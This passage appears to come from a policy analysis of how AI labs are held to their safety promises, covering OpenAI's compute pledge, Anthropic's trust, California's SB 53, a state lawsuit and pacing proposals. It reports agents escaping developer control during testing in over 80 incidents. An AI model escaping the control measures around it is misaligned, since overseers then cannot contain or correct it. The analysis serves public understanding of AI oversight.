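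The foundation's directors also have little independence from the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. The second of them, Paul Christiano, joined about a month before the deadline. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of that summer's breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. Outsiders still can't tell whether the committee has ever used its powers against management's wishes.

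Anthropic gives a similar role to a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Fortune's account of the company's stock-market filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. They therefore have no money to lose if the company spends more on safety. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single share. The trust's power does not expire, but the company's owners can amend the arrangement under certain conditions.

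There is no public case of the trustees overruling management. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The trustees may have agreed with the change, since a lone pause might achieve little, or they may not have thought it was their business. Either way, a structure that protects directors from shareholders doesn't oblige them to defend a particular promise.

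### SB 53 and the California lawsuit

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It is the first US law to make some of a lab's own safety promises binding. For the largest developers, it has three requirements that bear on those promises:

1. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it.
2. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, its management of them, or its compliance with the framework. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.
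3. It must not punish or contractually silence employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents when they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

The law doesn't prescribe a share of compute for alignment research. If OpenAI had written its 20% pledge into such a framework, failing to deliver it could now be a violation. But *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that expects enforcement therefore has a reason to leave out numerical promises.

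The second requirement may be more useful. In 2024, Jason Kwon wrote to senators that OpenAI was upholding its compute commitment. A similar letter could now bring a penalty if its claim were materially false and concerned the management of catastrophic risk. But to prove the claim false, the state would have to know what the company had promised, which was hard to establish for the original pledge.

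The third requirement covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not have protected Korbak even if his account is entirely accurate.

The first alleged breaches concern a simpler promise. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for three releases between June and September. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and points to its separate Preparedness Framework, under which it assessed the models. That framework has no category for loss of control, which had occurred in July.

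The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At the long-contract prices of August 2025, that would rent 20,000 H100-equivalents for about a day and a half, and 20,000 is the number implied by the most natural reading of the 2023 pledge. For a company of OpenAI's size, the fine matters less than the publicity and the chance that a court will demand internal records.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A year earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he had said the concessions he obtained would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it controls. Bonta alleges that OpenAI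 assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control but failed to follow its internal policies. No court has ruled on the claims.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An official with a subpoena can therefore get information that employees cannot safely publish, although Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI has withheld most of what he requested. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Counting 80 incidents as one violation each would bring the total to $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Courts can count violations in other ways, and a binding order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost the company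 far more.

The same approach could apply to compute, though no state has tried it. If a company wins staff or customers with a false claim about how much compute it uses for safety, a state might treat the claim as a deceptive business practice.

### Investors and pending bills

Anthropic became answerable to public investors when its shares began trading in November 2026. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents even if the mistake was honest. For later statements, investors generally have to show that the company knew the truth or recklessly disregarded it. A company can be liable for misstating a specific number, but rarely for vague assurances that safety comes first.

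Investors, however, may not lose money when a lab breaks a safety promise. Suppose Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety when the true figure was 3%. The missing 3% would have gone to work that probably brings in revenue sooner, so shareholders might have gained from the deception and would have no loss to sue over. They would have a case if the neglect led to an accident and the share price fell. Investor lawsuits therefore give a company more reason to avoid scandal than to fund research that may pay off in ten years.

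A share sale can also put pressure on executives to sound less worried. Stan (2026) reports in *'Panic-inducing'* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" to AI before Anthropic's listing.

Of the bills pending in December 2026, only California's SB 27 clearly covers compute allocation. The three federal proposals in the table come from *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December survey by the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

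| Bill | Main relevant provision | Would it reach compute allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Caps the largest developers' compute for frontier AI research | Yes, and a state agency could also set a minimum for safety |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets up evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Not directly |
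| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | Possibly, if it enforced the limit through compute |

A regulator under any of the federal bills might ask about safety research when deciding whether to allow a model. It could ask even without authority over how a company allocates its chips, much as a bank supervisor can ask about staffing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, by which time the labs' compute may have grown several-fold.

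### Competition and the leaders' pacing proposals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally matched labs each promise to move nine percentage points of their compute from capabilities to safety research. By Gan's estimate, keeping the promise would set a lab back by about a month in an 18-month race. If both labs keep it, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls about a month behind. Each lab therefore has a reason to break its promise whatever the other does, although both might prefer that both keep it.

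A lab is under more pressure to break a promise when keeping it takes a larger share of its resources. Supplying the promised fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would have been a real sacrifice that year, but by the end of 2025 the same chips were about 1% of the company's total. Competition might explain why executives refused the Superalignment team's requests in 2023 and 2024, but it would be a poor excuse for refusing the same amount now.

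In autumn 2026, lab leaders proposed several ways to slow or limit AI development. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). On 14 September, Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a slowdown treaty with China. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of that month, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

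A shared rule addresses the main problem, because a careful lab no longer falls behind when its rivals have to wait too. Amodei's version is stronger here, because a law would bind labs that disagree with him. Altman and Brockman's limits would rest on an agreement, which needs a way to check that everyone complies. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking US competition law. Neither plan would bind a Chinese lab without a treaty.

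None of these proposals, though, reserves compute for alignment research. A lab that had to wait 90 days could use that time to serve more customers or improve models below the limit. This happened on a small scale in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted Astra and used most of the freed chips for its other models. Pacing would leave chips with fewer profitable uses in research, so a lab would give up less profit by assigning them to safety, but somebody would still have to decide to do it.

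A leader also gives up little by calling for a common rule until the rule exists. Both companies can sincerely want one and keep training at full speed while they wait. A lab that wanted to show it was serious could promise a safety minimum now, at least for as long as its closest rivals matched it. This would limit what the lab could lose by acting first, and any rival that refused would have to explain why publicly.

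### What acted on OpenAI's pledge

Staff pressure is the only one of these forces that has visibly pushed a lab toward keeping a compute commitment, and it produced an explanation but no compute. After Leike resigned publicly and his colleagues spoke to reporters, senators asked about the 20% commitment and Kwon had to reply. He didn't have to prove that OpenAI was keeping its word, and by then the team that had wanted the compute no longer existed.

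The board crisis of 2023 probably hurt the Superalignment team. It deprived the team of Sutskever, its best advocate, and most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute then got worse. A board that challenges a chief executive and loses can leave the safety staff weaker than if the board had done nothing.

No court or regulator is known to have acted on the pledge. Competition had mixed effects. OpenAI made the pledge partly to keep researchers whom rivals would have hired, but it also wanted the chips for its products. More recently, Anthropic published its 6% figure days after Amodei called for a slowdown, to help show how labs might measure one. The company had made no promise about that number, so nobody could accuse it of falling short.
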